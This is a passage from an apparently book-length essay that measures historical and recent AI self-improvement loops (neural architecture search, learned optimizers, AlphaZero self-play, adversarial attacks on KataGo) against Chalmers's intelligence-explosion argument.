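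Giving the controller more choices didn't necessarily produce a better network. In a simpler version of the experiment, it found a network with an error rate of 5.50%. When it also had to choose how far each filter moves at every step, its best network had an error rate of 6.01%.

### Better networks, same designer

The controller improved during the search, since each reward changed what it proposed next. In that limited sense, the system learned to design networks. But a fixed, human-written rule made those changes, and the networks it designed could not take over the controller's job because they only classified photos. A network with an error rate of 3.65% is more accurate at recognizing images than one with an error rate of 5.5%, but it is no better at creating systems that recognize images.

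Zoph and Le came closer to closing the loop in a second experiment. They used the same method to design a recurrent cell, the repeating unit of a network that reads text one word at a time. The controller tried about 15,000 cells out of some 6 × 10¹⁶. Networks built from the best one reached a perplexity of 62.4 on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, against 66.0 for the previous record. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

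The new cell also beat the LSTM, the type of cell used in the controller. Zoph and Le could have rebuilt the controller from the new cell and run the search again, but they don't report trying it, and the controller in the 2017 follow-up was still an LSTM. The swap might well have made no difference, since choosing filter sizes has little in common with predicting the next word. But it would have directly tested whether a controller built from a better cell designs better networks, and a second round would have given a first estimate of k.

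These experiments can fairly be described as AI improving AI, but "self-improvement" is a stretch because the loop was open, meaning the resulting networks did not improve the search that produced them. Even after a thousand such searches had produced a thousand good image classifiers, the next search would be no easier unless people had learned something from the earlier ones. Neural architecture search therefore provides little evidence about whether G can amplify itself. It is more useful as evidence of how far a machine-made design carries over to new tasks and how much of the credit belongs to the machine.

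### Designs that carried over

The text cell also worked on tasks other than the one used to score it. When predicting individual characters instead of words, it needed 1.228 bits per character, compared with 1.243 for an LSTM of the same size. Zoph and Le then put it into Google's translation system, whose settings engineers had tuned for LSTMs, and it improved English-to-German translation by 0.5 points on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones.

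In a 2017 follow-up, Zoph and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10 because searching directly on ImageNet, a much larger set of bigger photos, would have taken too much computation. They searched for two small building blocks, or cells, one that kept the size of its input and one that halved it. They then stacked copies of these cells to form a full network, called NASNet, using as many copies as the task required. The search took four days on 500 GPUs.

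On ImageNet, the largest NASNet got 82.7% of images right on its first guess, 1.2 percentage points better than the best published human design, with 28% less computation. An unpublished human design matched its accuracy but needed almost twice the computation. A small NASNet for phones reached 74.0%, against 70.9% for the best human design that used similar computation. A system that used NASNet to locate objects in pictures scored 43.1%, compared with the previous best of 39.1%.

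This is real transfer, and much clearer than anything in Eurisko's record, but it has limits. Only the cell's design carried over, so Zoph and colleagues had to train every ImageNet network from scratch. They also decided by hand how many cells to stack and how wide to make them. All of the new tasks involved photos. The transfer was also partly their own achievement, because they had designed the search space so that a cell's structure wouldn't depend on image size or network depth. They describe this space as the paper's main contribution.

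### What random search can do

If the search space accounts for most of the networks' accuracy, random search within it should do nearly as well as a trained controller. Zoph and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and found that, after short training runs, the controller's best network was just over one percentage point more accurate than the best from random search. They noted that the gap was smaller than in the 2016 paper and concluded that their search space was well constructed. Elsken and colleagues cite a comparison by Esteban Real and others in which random search reached an error of about 4%, while reinforcement learning and evolution both reached about 3.5%.

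Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, suspected that researchers had been making random search look worse than it is. One leading method, ENAS, trains a controller, as Zoph and Le did, but saves time by letting all candidates share one set of weights. The paper introducing ENAS had compared it with a single random architecture. Another leading method, DARTS, blends all the options and uses gradient descent to work out which ones matter. The paper introducing DARTS had compared it with 8 random architectures for text and 24 for images.

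Li and Talwalkar built two stronger versions of random search and gave them about as much computing time as DARTS. The first used early stopping. It trained many random architectures briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those for four times as long, and repeated the process. It evaluated more than 700 architectures for CIFAR-10 in nine GPU-days. The second used shared weights, as ENAS does, but picked a random architecture for each training step. It then scored thousands of random candidates with the shared weights and retrained the most promising from scratch.

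| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as run for the DARTS paper | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| ENAS | 2.89% | 56.3 |
| DARTS | 2.76% | 55.7 |

The CIFAR-10 figure for ENAS is its best result, while the others are averages. DARTS stayed slightly ahead on images, and random search with shared weights was slightly ahead on text. Differences this small don't mean much. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the text search with different random seeds, perplexity went from 55.5 to 56.5, and six runs on CIFAR-10 gave errors from 2.85% to 3.00%. They also checked 12 papers from major conferences and found that none had released everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

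In *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) compared search methods with an even weaker baseline, an architecture picked at random from the same search space. They ran each method ten times and trained the chosen and random architectures in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the random picks averaged 96.48% accuracy, DARTS 96.62%, ENAS 96.76%, and NAO, a method that predicts how well untried architectures will do, 96.86%. The leads of ENAS and NAO are probably not due to chance, but they are less than half a percentage point. On Penn Treebank, the random picks beat both DARTS and NAO on average.

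Yu and colleagues give two explanations. One is that people had narrowed the search space so much that nearly every network in it was good. Networks picked from it at random had an average error of 3.52%, slightly lower than that of the network Zoph and Le found after 12,800 trials. Part of that low error is due to better training methods, which people had also developed. For example, cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, lowered the error of one NASNet from 3.41% to 2.65%, a larger difference than any between methods in the table.

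The other explanation is that weight sharing made the evaluator unreliable. To test this, Yu and colleagues used NAS-Bench-101, a public table of 423,624 architectures that other researchers had trained individually. Rankings based on shared weights had a correlation of only 0.195 with the true rankings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. With shared weights, the best architecture ENAS found in ten runs had a 7% chance of beating the best of ten random picks. The chance rose to 90% when ENAS learned from the true scores.

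So a search strategy can learn something useful if its evaluator is accurate. I wouldn't make too much of the 90%, though.

Training a controller takes far more than ten scores, and a random search given the same number would be much harder to beat. The best architecture in NAS-Bench-101 is 95.06% accurate, so no search strategy can do better without a new search space.

Defenders of the field replied with harder tests. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, compared efficient search with random search on a series of larger and more difficult spaces. The results depended on the problem, but on some large, realistic tasks the efficient methods were substantially better. This fits the earlier findings, since a good strategy matters more when good designs are rare. White and colleagues still call the search space perhaps the most essential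 ingredient. They describe a trade-off in which a small space full of hand-picked choices is easy to search, while a large one made of primitive parts takes longer but could contain something new. (AutoML-Zero, a later Google project, took the second option to an extreme by searching for entire learning algorithms.)

### Language models as designers

Since at least 2023, researchers have used language models to avoid the fixed search space. These models can write the code for a new architecture directly, so nobody has to list the options in advance.

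Much of the recent work concerns linear attention. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, compares each word with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a fixed-size memory, and designs differ in what they store, erase and look up.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system in which OpenAI's models o3 and GPT-4.1 proposed designs, wrote and debugged the code, and analyzed the results. It ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million parameters (weights), and 1,350 of these beat DeltaNet, a human design. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, where 105 beat the existing designs, and then five at 1.3 billion. Across 14 tests, the best of the five averaged 0.97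 points more than DeltaNet, while Mamba2, a strong human design, averaged 0.34 points more.

Most of that lead came from the eight tests that the search had used for scoring. The best design gained 1.52 points on those tests but only 0.25 on six new ones. All five designs also trained more slowly than DeltaNet and used more memory, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation. The design rules that ASI-ARCH worked out provide better evidence of transfer, because they improved three other families of networks, by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points.

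Xu and colleagues report that the number of record-beating designs grew almost linearly, with no sign of saturation. But a steady supply of designs that beat a fixed baseline doesn't mean that the best design improves steadily. A language model that classified the origins of the system's ideas traced about half to a library of human research that Xu and colleagues had supplied, and only 10% to original thinking. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and extends the approach to training data and training algorithms.

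*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more careful search by a team of 16 agents. All ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but had backgrounds in different scientific fields. Over 80 rounds, the team tested 63 candidate architectures at 150 million parameters. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory that holds information relevant to every query, and updates this memory before the main one.

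Liu, An and colleagues then trained this design at 1.3 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation as for the designs they compared it with. It beat its starting point, Gated DeltaNet-2, in every category. This included a 0.9-point lead on retrieving facts from real documents, a task on which the search had never tested designs. But its lead on artificial retrieval tests shrank from 4 points at the small scale to 0.4.

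They also removed parts of the team to see which mattered. The full team's best design, found in round 68, scored 1.04 on a combined measure of improvement over Gated DeltaNet-2. Without the scientific backgrounds, the best score was 0.54, and the search stopped improving after round 22. These comparisons seem to rest on one search each, so Li and Talwalkar's warning about random seeds applies here too. In another search, the agents' only goal was to predict text well, and the gains were largely limited to that goal. The resulting design was much better than the original winner on one text-prediction test, but worse at retrieval and common-sense reasoning.

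Older search methods are still useful alongside language models. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) warns that the designs language models propose tend to stick to a narrow set of patterns from their training data. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), sampling designs from a language model brought quick gains that soon leveled off, and a conventional search starting from that point found further improvements. The language model had also designed the search space for that search, which people used to do, though weaker models sometimes failed to produce a usable one.

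That last result is a hint that a better language model is also a better designer of networks, which was not true of image classifiers. But these studies have not closed the loop, since none reports putting a new architecture into the model that did the searching. Xu and colleagues call their loop closed because each experiment informs the next proposal, yet o3 and GPT-4.1 did not change during the search, apart from the notes they could consult. Closing the loop would mean training a far larger model with the new design, giving it the same search to run, and checking whether it finds better architectures than its predecessor did.

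## Learning algorithms found by search, and an optimizer that trained itself

An optimizer can help make its own successor, whereas the image classifiers that architecture search produced couldn't take over the search. An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. Researchers can build one out of a small neural network, whose own weights also have to be trained by an optimizer, so they can use one good optimizer to train the next. A team at Google tried this in 2020 and 2021, and the result is the clearest closed loop in AutoML.

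### What an optimizer does

Training consists of many small steps. At each one, the program runs the network on a batch of examples and calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. It then works out the gradient, which says how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The optimizer turns this into an update. The simplest rule, gradient descent, is

new weight = old weight − α × gradient,

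where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, a gradient of 2 lowers the weight by 0.2. If α is too small, training takes forever, and if it is too large, the loss can shoot up instead of falling. Adam, a popular rule from 2014, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to scale the step. People designed these rules, and they usually still have to choose a learning rate for each new network.

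### Evolving a learning algorithm from scratch

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to discover the whole learning algorithm, including the network. Each candidate was a short program with one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the right answers. Its instructions came from a list of 65 operations at roughly high-school level, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The list left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. Starting from a population of empty programs, the search repeatedly picked a few, copied the best of them, changed the copy at random and removed the oldest program from the population.

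The first tasks were artificial: a program had to predict one number from eight others. In the hardest of these, the right answers came from a "teacher", a two-layer network with random weights. When Real and colleagues scored programs on a single teacher, evolution produced a program with that teacher's weights written into it. When they used 100 teachers, no fixed set of weights worked for all of them, and evolution produced a program that learned the weights. It had rediscovered gradient descent with backpropagation, the standard method of calculating gradients layer by layer. The search had some help, because for these tasks it could use only operations that a two-layer network needs.

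A second experiment allowed nearly all the operations. The programs had to distinguish two of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, and the search shrank each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. The search ran on 10,000 processes for five days. The best program added noise to its inputs and combined weights from different stages of training, both known techniques. On full-sized pictures it was right 84.06% of the time, against 82.22% for a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, and it also beat that network on three other image collections. The gains did transfer, but accuracy was very low. Guessing would score 50% on these two-way choices, while the networks from architecture search were over 96% accurate with all ten categories.

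Even for the simplest task, only about one random program in ten million was acceptable, and evolution found acceptable programs five times as often as random search. The programs in the search space had no loops and read one example at a time, so they couldn't express convolution, the sliding-filter operation behind most image networks.

The loop was also open. Real and colleagues name Lenat's work as a forerunner but "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement", so no program ever changed the search that had produced it. (They also cite a 1991 experiment in evolving learning rules by Chalmers, two decades before his paper on the singularity.)

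### Training an optimizer

A learned optimizer replaces the update formula with a neural network. For each weight in the model being trained, the network takes in the gradient and some running averages and outputs a change to that weight. The same small network handles every weight, so it can train models of any size.

Training the optimizer itself takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, it trains an ordinary model for a fixed number of steps, and the model's loss shows how well it did. The outer loop uses that loss to improve the optimizer's own weights, θ. Calculating a gradient through thousands of inner steps is unstable, so researchers often estimate it by experiment:

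1. Pick a small random change ε to the optimizer's weights.
2. Train one model with the optimizer θ + ε, and an identical model with θ − ε.
3. Compare the losses L. The estimated gradient is ε × [L(θ + ε) − L(θ − ε)] / 2σ², averaged over many choices of ε, where σ² is the variance of the random changes.
4. Pass this estimate to an optimizer, which updates θ.

Researchers have usually used Adam for the last step. If a learned optimizer does it instead, the loop is closed.

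### The optimizers that trained each other

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a learned optimizer on about 6,000 small tasks, using about 60,000 processor cores for a month (*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, 2020). On new tasks of the same kind, it did better on average than Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task, but worse than a hand-designed optimizer with the best of 100 settings.

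They then used it to train a new, randomly initialized optimizer of the same design, which gained nothing over training with Adam. The new optimizer improved about as fast as it did with Adam for 10,000 outer steps, then got worse. The old optimizer had learned from runs of about 10,000 steps, and Metz and colleagues suggest that it needed longer ones. Training with the old optimizer also made no progress until they capped the size of the gradients, as they did for Adam.

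A year later, *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) described a version that used no hand-designed optimizer. Ten learned optimizers started with random weights and trained each other. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that had been training it. Half the time, it also assigned a different member of the group as the trainer.

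At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged, as expected when the optimizers training them were also untrained. After several days they matched Adam at a single fixed learning rate. Progress then sped up because they were better trainers, and by the end of the ten-day run they outperformed Adam with its learning rate tuned for each task. Metz and colleagues call this a positive feedback loop.

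If each three-hour comparison counts as a round, k must have been above 1 for part of the run, which Eurisko's record can't establish for Eurisko. But the paper doesn't report the successive gains or whether they were shrinking when the run ended. The scores were based on the loss, which has a limit, as test accuracy does. Much of the improvement was also catching up, from random weights to about the level people had reached by hand.

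The loop was not entirely self-sufficient either, because a fixed, human-written rule chose which optimizers survived. Metz and colleagues report no run that used this rule without self-training, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. They tested the final optimizers only on the kinds of task used in training, so the experiment provides no evidence of transfer.

### VeLO and the limits of scale

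The next attempt, *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), was much larger. It used about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip) to train a "versatile learned optimizer" that needed no tuning. The optimizer beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 fairly small test tasks. On about half of them, Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss.

VeLO was worse at training its successor. The team had it train a new optimizer of exactly the same design, on about 4,000 machines. The loss fell at first, then diverged after about 500 steps. VeLO did better at training the simpler design from 2020, which kept improving for a while. But after three days, that optimizer had got no further than matching tuned Adam on just over half the tasks. Metz and colleagues concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach".

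In Chalmers's terms, G here is the ability to train ordinary networks, and G′ is the ability to produce an optimizer that has G. VeLO had more G than earlier learned optimizers, but not enough G′ to make another VeLO. This is imperfect evidence against assuming that G′ rises with G, because VeLO's design was harder to train than the older one and the runs were too expensive to repeat carefully. The 2021 group may have done better because its selection rule kept good trainers of optimizers as well as good optimizers. VeLO's training tasks also included some learned optimizers, but only as one kind of task among many.

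The speedup a better optimizer can give this loop is also limited. It may reduce the number of outer steps, but each step still requires training many models to estimate the gradient, and the optimizer does not make those estimates less noisy.

VeLO also had trouble with ordinary models when they were much larger than those it had learned from. Its performance fell behind above roughly 500 million weights, and on a language model with 8 billion weights it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer. It also became unreliable in runs of more than about 200,000 steps, the longest it had trained on. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot that was supposed to learn to walk learned only to stand still.

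Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO against five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings, on four larger tasks from a standard benchmark. Adam scored 1.00 for speed in reaching the training targets, where 1 means fastest on every task, and VeLO scored 0.19. VeLO did need tuning, in a sense, because the user has to specify how many steps the run will take. Changing that number by a quarter determined whether VeLO reached some targets.

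Four tasks are not many, and the original team found that VeLO matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six tasks from the same benchmark. Rezk and colleagues suspect that their version of Adam had a better schedule for lowering the learning rate. Even so, an advantage that depends on how carefully someone set up Adam is much less than VeLO's first results suggested.

### Learned optimizers in 2026

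Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, trained an optimizer in only 4.5 GPU-hours. The optimizer learned on four sets of images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, in runs of up to 2,000 steps. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the networks it had learned from, and beat both VeLO and AdamW, a common variant of Adam. In a 50,000-step run on ImageNet, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps.

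This enormous saving came from changes people made by hand. They had the learned network choose only the direction of each update, normalized the update's size, and left the learning rate for the user to tune. They also added orthogonalization, a step from the hand-designed 2024 optimizer Muon that evens out an update across its different directions. One version of Celo2 differed from Muon only in applying this step to its learned update instead of to a running average of gradients. On a language model with 124 million weights, their final losses were 3.3559 and 3.3564. The learned part made almost no difference in that comparison, much as the trained controllers in architecture search did little better than random choice.

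*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) introduces ELO, a method for training optimizers to handle long runs. Small errors in early updates accumulate, so a learned optimizer tends to fail late in a run, where it has had the least training. ELO often starts the optimizer's training from a saved point late in an earlier run. To keep this stable, ELO at first trains the optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one. With this training, Celo2 outperformed AdamW and Muon on language models of 30 and 124 million weights, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues write that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones, which remain the usual choice in practice.

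Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, trained a small optimizer in under one GPU-hour, on runs of only 160 steps. It still worked in runs of 250,000 steps, where it clearly beat Adam on one tiny language model and roughly matched it on another. It also tied with Adam on a model with 109.5 million weights, but the tie means little because neither optimizer seems to have trained that model well. Both finished with a loss of 7.41, more than twice that of the tiny model on the same kind of task.

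| Optimizer | What it learned on | Largest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | Thousands of tasks, up to 200,000 steps | 8 billion weights | Worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer |
| Celo2 | Four tiny image tasks, up to 2,000 steps | 1.3 billion weights | Better than AdamW |
| Celo2 with ELO | Four tiny image tasks, with restarts late in the run | 1.3 billion weights | Better than AdamW, worse than Muon |
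| Choi and colleagues | Four tiny image and synthetic tasks, 160 steps | 109.5 million weights | Tied with Adam |

Learned optimizers therefore transfer much better than they did in 2022, and a good one can now compete with the best hand-designed rules at moderate sizes. But none of these three projects reports using its optimizer to train the next one, and Huang and colleagues trained theirs with AdamW.

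### Faster training and better models

If the loop had continued, with each optimizer training a faster one, the gain would have been in training speed, which a lab can also get by buying more chips. If VeLO really cut the number of steps to a quarter, and each step took as much computation as before, it would save three-quarters of the computation. It would save as much computation as its own training used once people had applied it to runs that would otherwise take about 5,300 TPU-months in total. The finished models' abilities would still depend on their size, architecture and data, which an optimizer doesn't change.

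Faster progress on the training data may not produce a better model. In one of Rezk and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a network trained with Adam got 98.6% of the training photos right and one trained with VeLO got 97.4%, but on new photos the VeLO network did better, with 72.9% to 69.9%. They think the Adam network was overfitting, or learning details of the training photos that don't carry over to others. On a task like this, an optimizer that fit the training photos even better could make the network worse at recognizing new ones.

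## AlphaZero: self-play in board games

In 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI lab, used a self-improvement loop to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that played the board game Go much better than any human. It began by playing random moves and learned entirely from self-play, meaning games against itself. A more general version, AlphaZero, learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

Self-play produced far larger gains in Go than Eurisko or the learned optimizers did in their tasks, so it is a better test of whether a self-improving ability stays confined to its domain.

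### The training loop

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. AlphaGo Zero plays by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how each improves the other:

1. The network takes in the position and the last few moves. It puts out a probability p for every possible move and a number v between −1 and 1, which estimates who will win.
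2. A tree search improves on these probabilities. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of likely moves until it reaches a new position, and the network then evaluates that position. The number of times the search tried each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
3. The program chooses its move using π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The outcome z is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
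4. Training adjusts the network so that p gets closer to π and v gets closer to z.
5. The adjusted network guides the search in the next batch of games.

The search can correct the network because it doesn't only follow the moves the network prefers. At each step it picks the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average value of the positions it has reached through that move and

U = C × P × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move).

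P is the network's probability for the move and C is a constant. Suppose C = 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. A move with P = 0.6 that it has tried 80 times gets a U of 0.6 × 10/81, or 0.07. A move with P = 0.1 that it has tried 4 times gets 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.2. The search will try the second move next, unless the first move's average result is better by more than 0.13.

Training minimizes this loss:

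l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. When v is 0.8, the penalty is 0.04 if the player wins and 3.24 if the player loses. The second term, summed over all moves, is smallest when p equals π, so it trains the network to predict immediately the move probabilities that the search took 1,600 simulations to compute. The third term is a small penalty on large weights θ, which discourages overfitting.

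People gave the program the rules of Go, the fact that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent to the original, and the search settings, which they tuned again between the first and second runs. The program received no human games or advice on strategy.

### Millions of games

An earlier version of the program, AlphaGo Lee, had learned partly from human games and beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 36 hours of training. After three days it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using 4 TPUs against AlphaGo Lee's 48. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then spent 40 days training a network with twice as many layers. It beat AlphaGo Master, a version that had started from human games and won 60–0 against top professionals online.

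DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games alone. This network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use and came to prefer some that were previously unknown. But it was late to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn almost immediately.

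*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero with most of the Go-specific parts removed. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries of the board, and its search settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go, apart from the amount of random exploration.

| Program | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Wins, draws and losses |
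|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee | 100, 0, 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | 89, 0, 11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, first run | 60, 0, 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo, both champion programs, relied on evaluation rules developed for their particular games. AlphaZero's training times look short because 5,000 TPUs played games in parallel while another 64 trained the network. Its nine hours of chess training would have taken a single chip about five years.

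Progress was much faster early on. AlphaZero started from random moves and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. After the full run, it scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish, counting draws as half a point. That score corresponds to a lead of only about 100 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. The comparison is rough, because the match allowed more thinking time than the games used to produce the training curve, and frequent draws make differences in chess look smaller. The training schedule also lowered the learning rate three times, so self-play alone doesn't explain the shape of the curve.

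### Whether Go skill amplifies itself

Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses AlphaGo Zero to make Good's intelligence explosion seem less far-fetched. The comparison is partly right, because the current player produces all the games its successor learns from. In Chalmers's terms, G is skill at Go and G′ is the ability to create a system with that skill, so the player contributes to G′ by producing those games.

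After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it played with search and 3,055 without it. Each round of training pushed the network toward the moves it chose with search, which were much stronger than those it chose alone. As the network improved, its play with search improved too.

The player's games trained its successor, but nothing it learned could change the search method, the loss or the network's architecture. These mattered a great deal. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games. Switching to a residual network, which has shortcuts between layers, added over 600 Elo points. Combining AlphaGo Lee's two networks into one added about another 600. People made both changes, and a player 1,000 points stronger would have been no better at thinking of them.

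Chalmers's definition requires G′ to rise in proportion to G. The slowdown suggests that it didn't, but this depends on the scale. If a program gains 100 Elo points every day, k is 1 in Elo points. But its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise by 78% a day, so each gain in odds is larger than the last. The choice of scale doesn't change the practical fact that AlphaZero improved much less in the second half of its chess training than in the first.

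AlphaGo Zero had a rule that worked much like the minimum step size in Chalmers's argument. A new network took over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. Under such a rule, slower progress shows up as a longer wait between steps instead of smaller steps. (AlphaZero dropped the rule and simply kept updating one network.)

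Skill at a board game also has a limit, since nothing can beat perfect play. In 2021, Andy Jones studied how AlphaZero-style players approach this limit in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The players got stronger with more computation until they were close to perfect, and the same amount of computation produced less skill on larger boards. Letting a player search for longer could also make up for less training. In these experiments, people decided how much computation to supply, and getting better at Hex did not increase it.

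Skill at Go amplifies itself, but only in one respect and up to a point. The structural obstacle, one of the two Chalmers describes, clearly applies. But self-play made large gains before it slowed down, so it is reasonable to ask what else improved.

### What moved between games

Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate network for each of AlphaZero's three games, starting from random weights each time, although AlphaZero is often described as one program that mastered all three. The networks couldn't have played each other's games because their inputs and outputs differ. The chess network takes in an 8 × 8 board and chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, while the Go network takes in a 19 × 19 board and chooses among 362. Nobody showed that what the chess network had learned was useless for Go. Testing that would require building a network that accepts both games, training it on chess,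 and seeing whether it then learned Go faster, and the paper reports no such experiment.

Within each game, AlphaZero's skill was broad. In chess, for example, it beat Stockfish from each of the 12 most popular human openings, not just from the ones it played most often.

The same method worked in different games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that an approach could be both general and strong. DeepMind's later system MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of relying on the rules, and mastered Atari video games as well as board games. AlphaTensor used a related method to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, and AlphaProof used one to prove theorems.

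People adapted AlphaZero's method to other problems. For AlphaTensor, they turned the search for an algorithm into a single-player game in which each move was a step of the calculation and shorter solutions scored better. For AlphaProof, the moves were steps in a proof, and a proof checker provided the score. Neither idea came from AlphaZero, and improving its chess would not have helped it produce them.

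Matrix multiplication and formal proof also have two unusual things in common with Go: a computer can work out exactly what each move does, and it can tell whether the attempt succeeded. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn pointed out that all of the self-play successes had come in settings that one can simulate perfectly. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalize readily, since few real goals are as simple as winning a game. Domingos was too pessimistic about mathematics. But formal proof is much more like a board game than driving or surgery is, so AlphaProof's success doesn't really count against Finn. (Researchers have also applied self-play to simulated worlds and to language models, with different results.)

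### Beating a superhuman program by playing badly

Even within Go, self-play can produce a program that is called superhuman but still has weaknesses an opponent can learn to exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo, an open-source program trained in the style of AlphaZero and the strongest one publicly available at the time. These adversaries learned in much the same way as KataGo, but they played against a fixed copy of it instead of themselves and could use its network to predict its replies.

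The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained another adversary.

The new opponent instead got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of games.

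Yet the adversaries are bad at Go. They beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but even amateurs can beat them. No single number per player can account for all three results, which is a difficulty for any argument that treats Go skill as a single quantity, as Chalmers's G does.

The ring attack also worked on other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out themselves. A likely explanation is that self-play tests a program only against a copy of itself. The program learns to punish the mistakes its copy makes, but if neither side ever builds a ring, training doesn't expose the program's misjudgment of rings. In theory, an idealized form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo was still a long way from that after more than 15,000 GPU-days of training.

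KataGo's developers trained it on such positions to fix the problem, but Wang and colleagues could still exploit the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defenses. The first trained KataGo through self-play from positions that the attack had produced. The second repeatedly trained a new adversary to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, then trained KataGo to counter it. Both defenses worked against the original attack but not against newly trained adversaries. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness, but the new network was also vulnerable.

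The arms race is the most interesting failure because it gave the loop an evaluator that searched for weaknesses. The player still learned to stop particular attacks without learning a defense that would have stopped them all.

### Nim

Nim is much simpler than Go. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. There is an easy rule for perfect play. A player writes the size of each heap in binary, counts the 1s in each column, and makes a move that leaves every count even. Such a move always exists unless every count is already even, in which case the player will lose against perfect play.

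With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, for example, the binary numbers are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The first and last columns contain an odd number of 1s. Taking the entire heap of 9 makes both even, so that is the winning move.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards like this one. They used the rule to check how well its network could tell winning positions from losing ones.

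| Heaps | Possible positions | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% |
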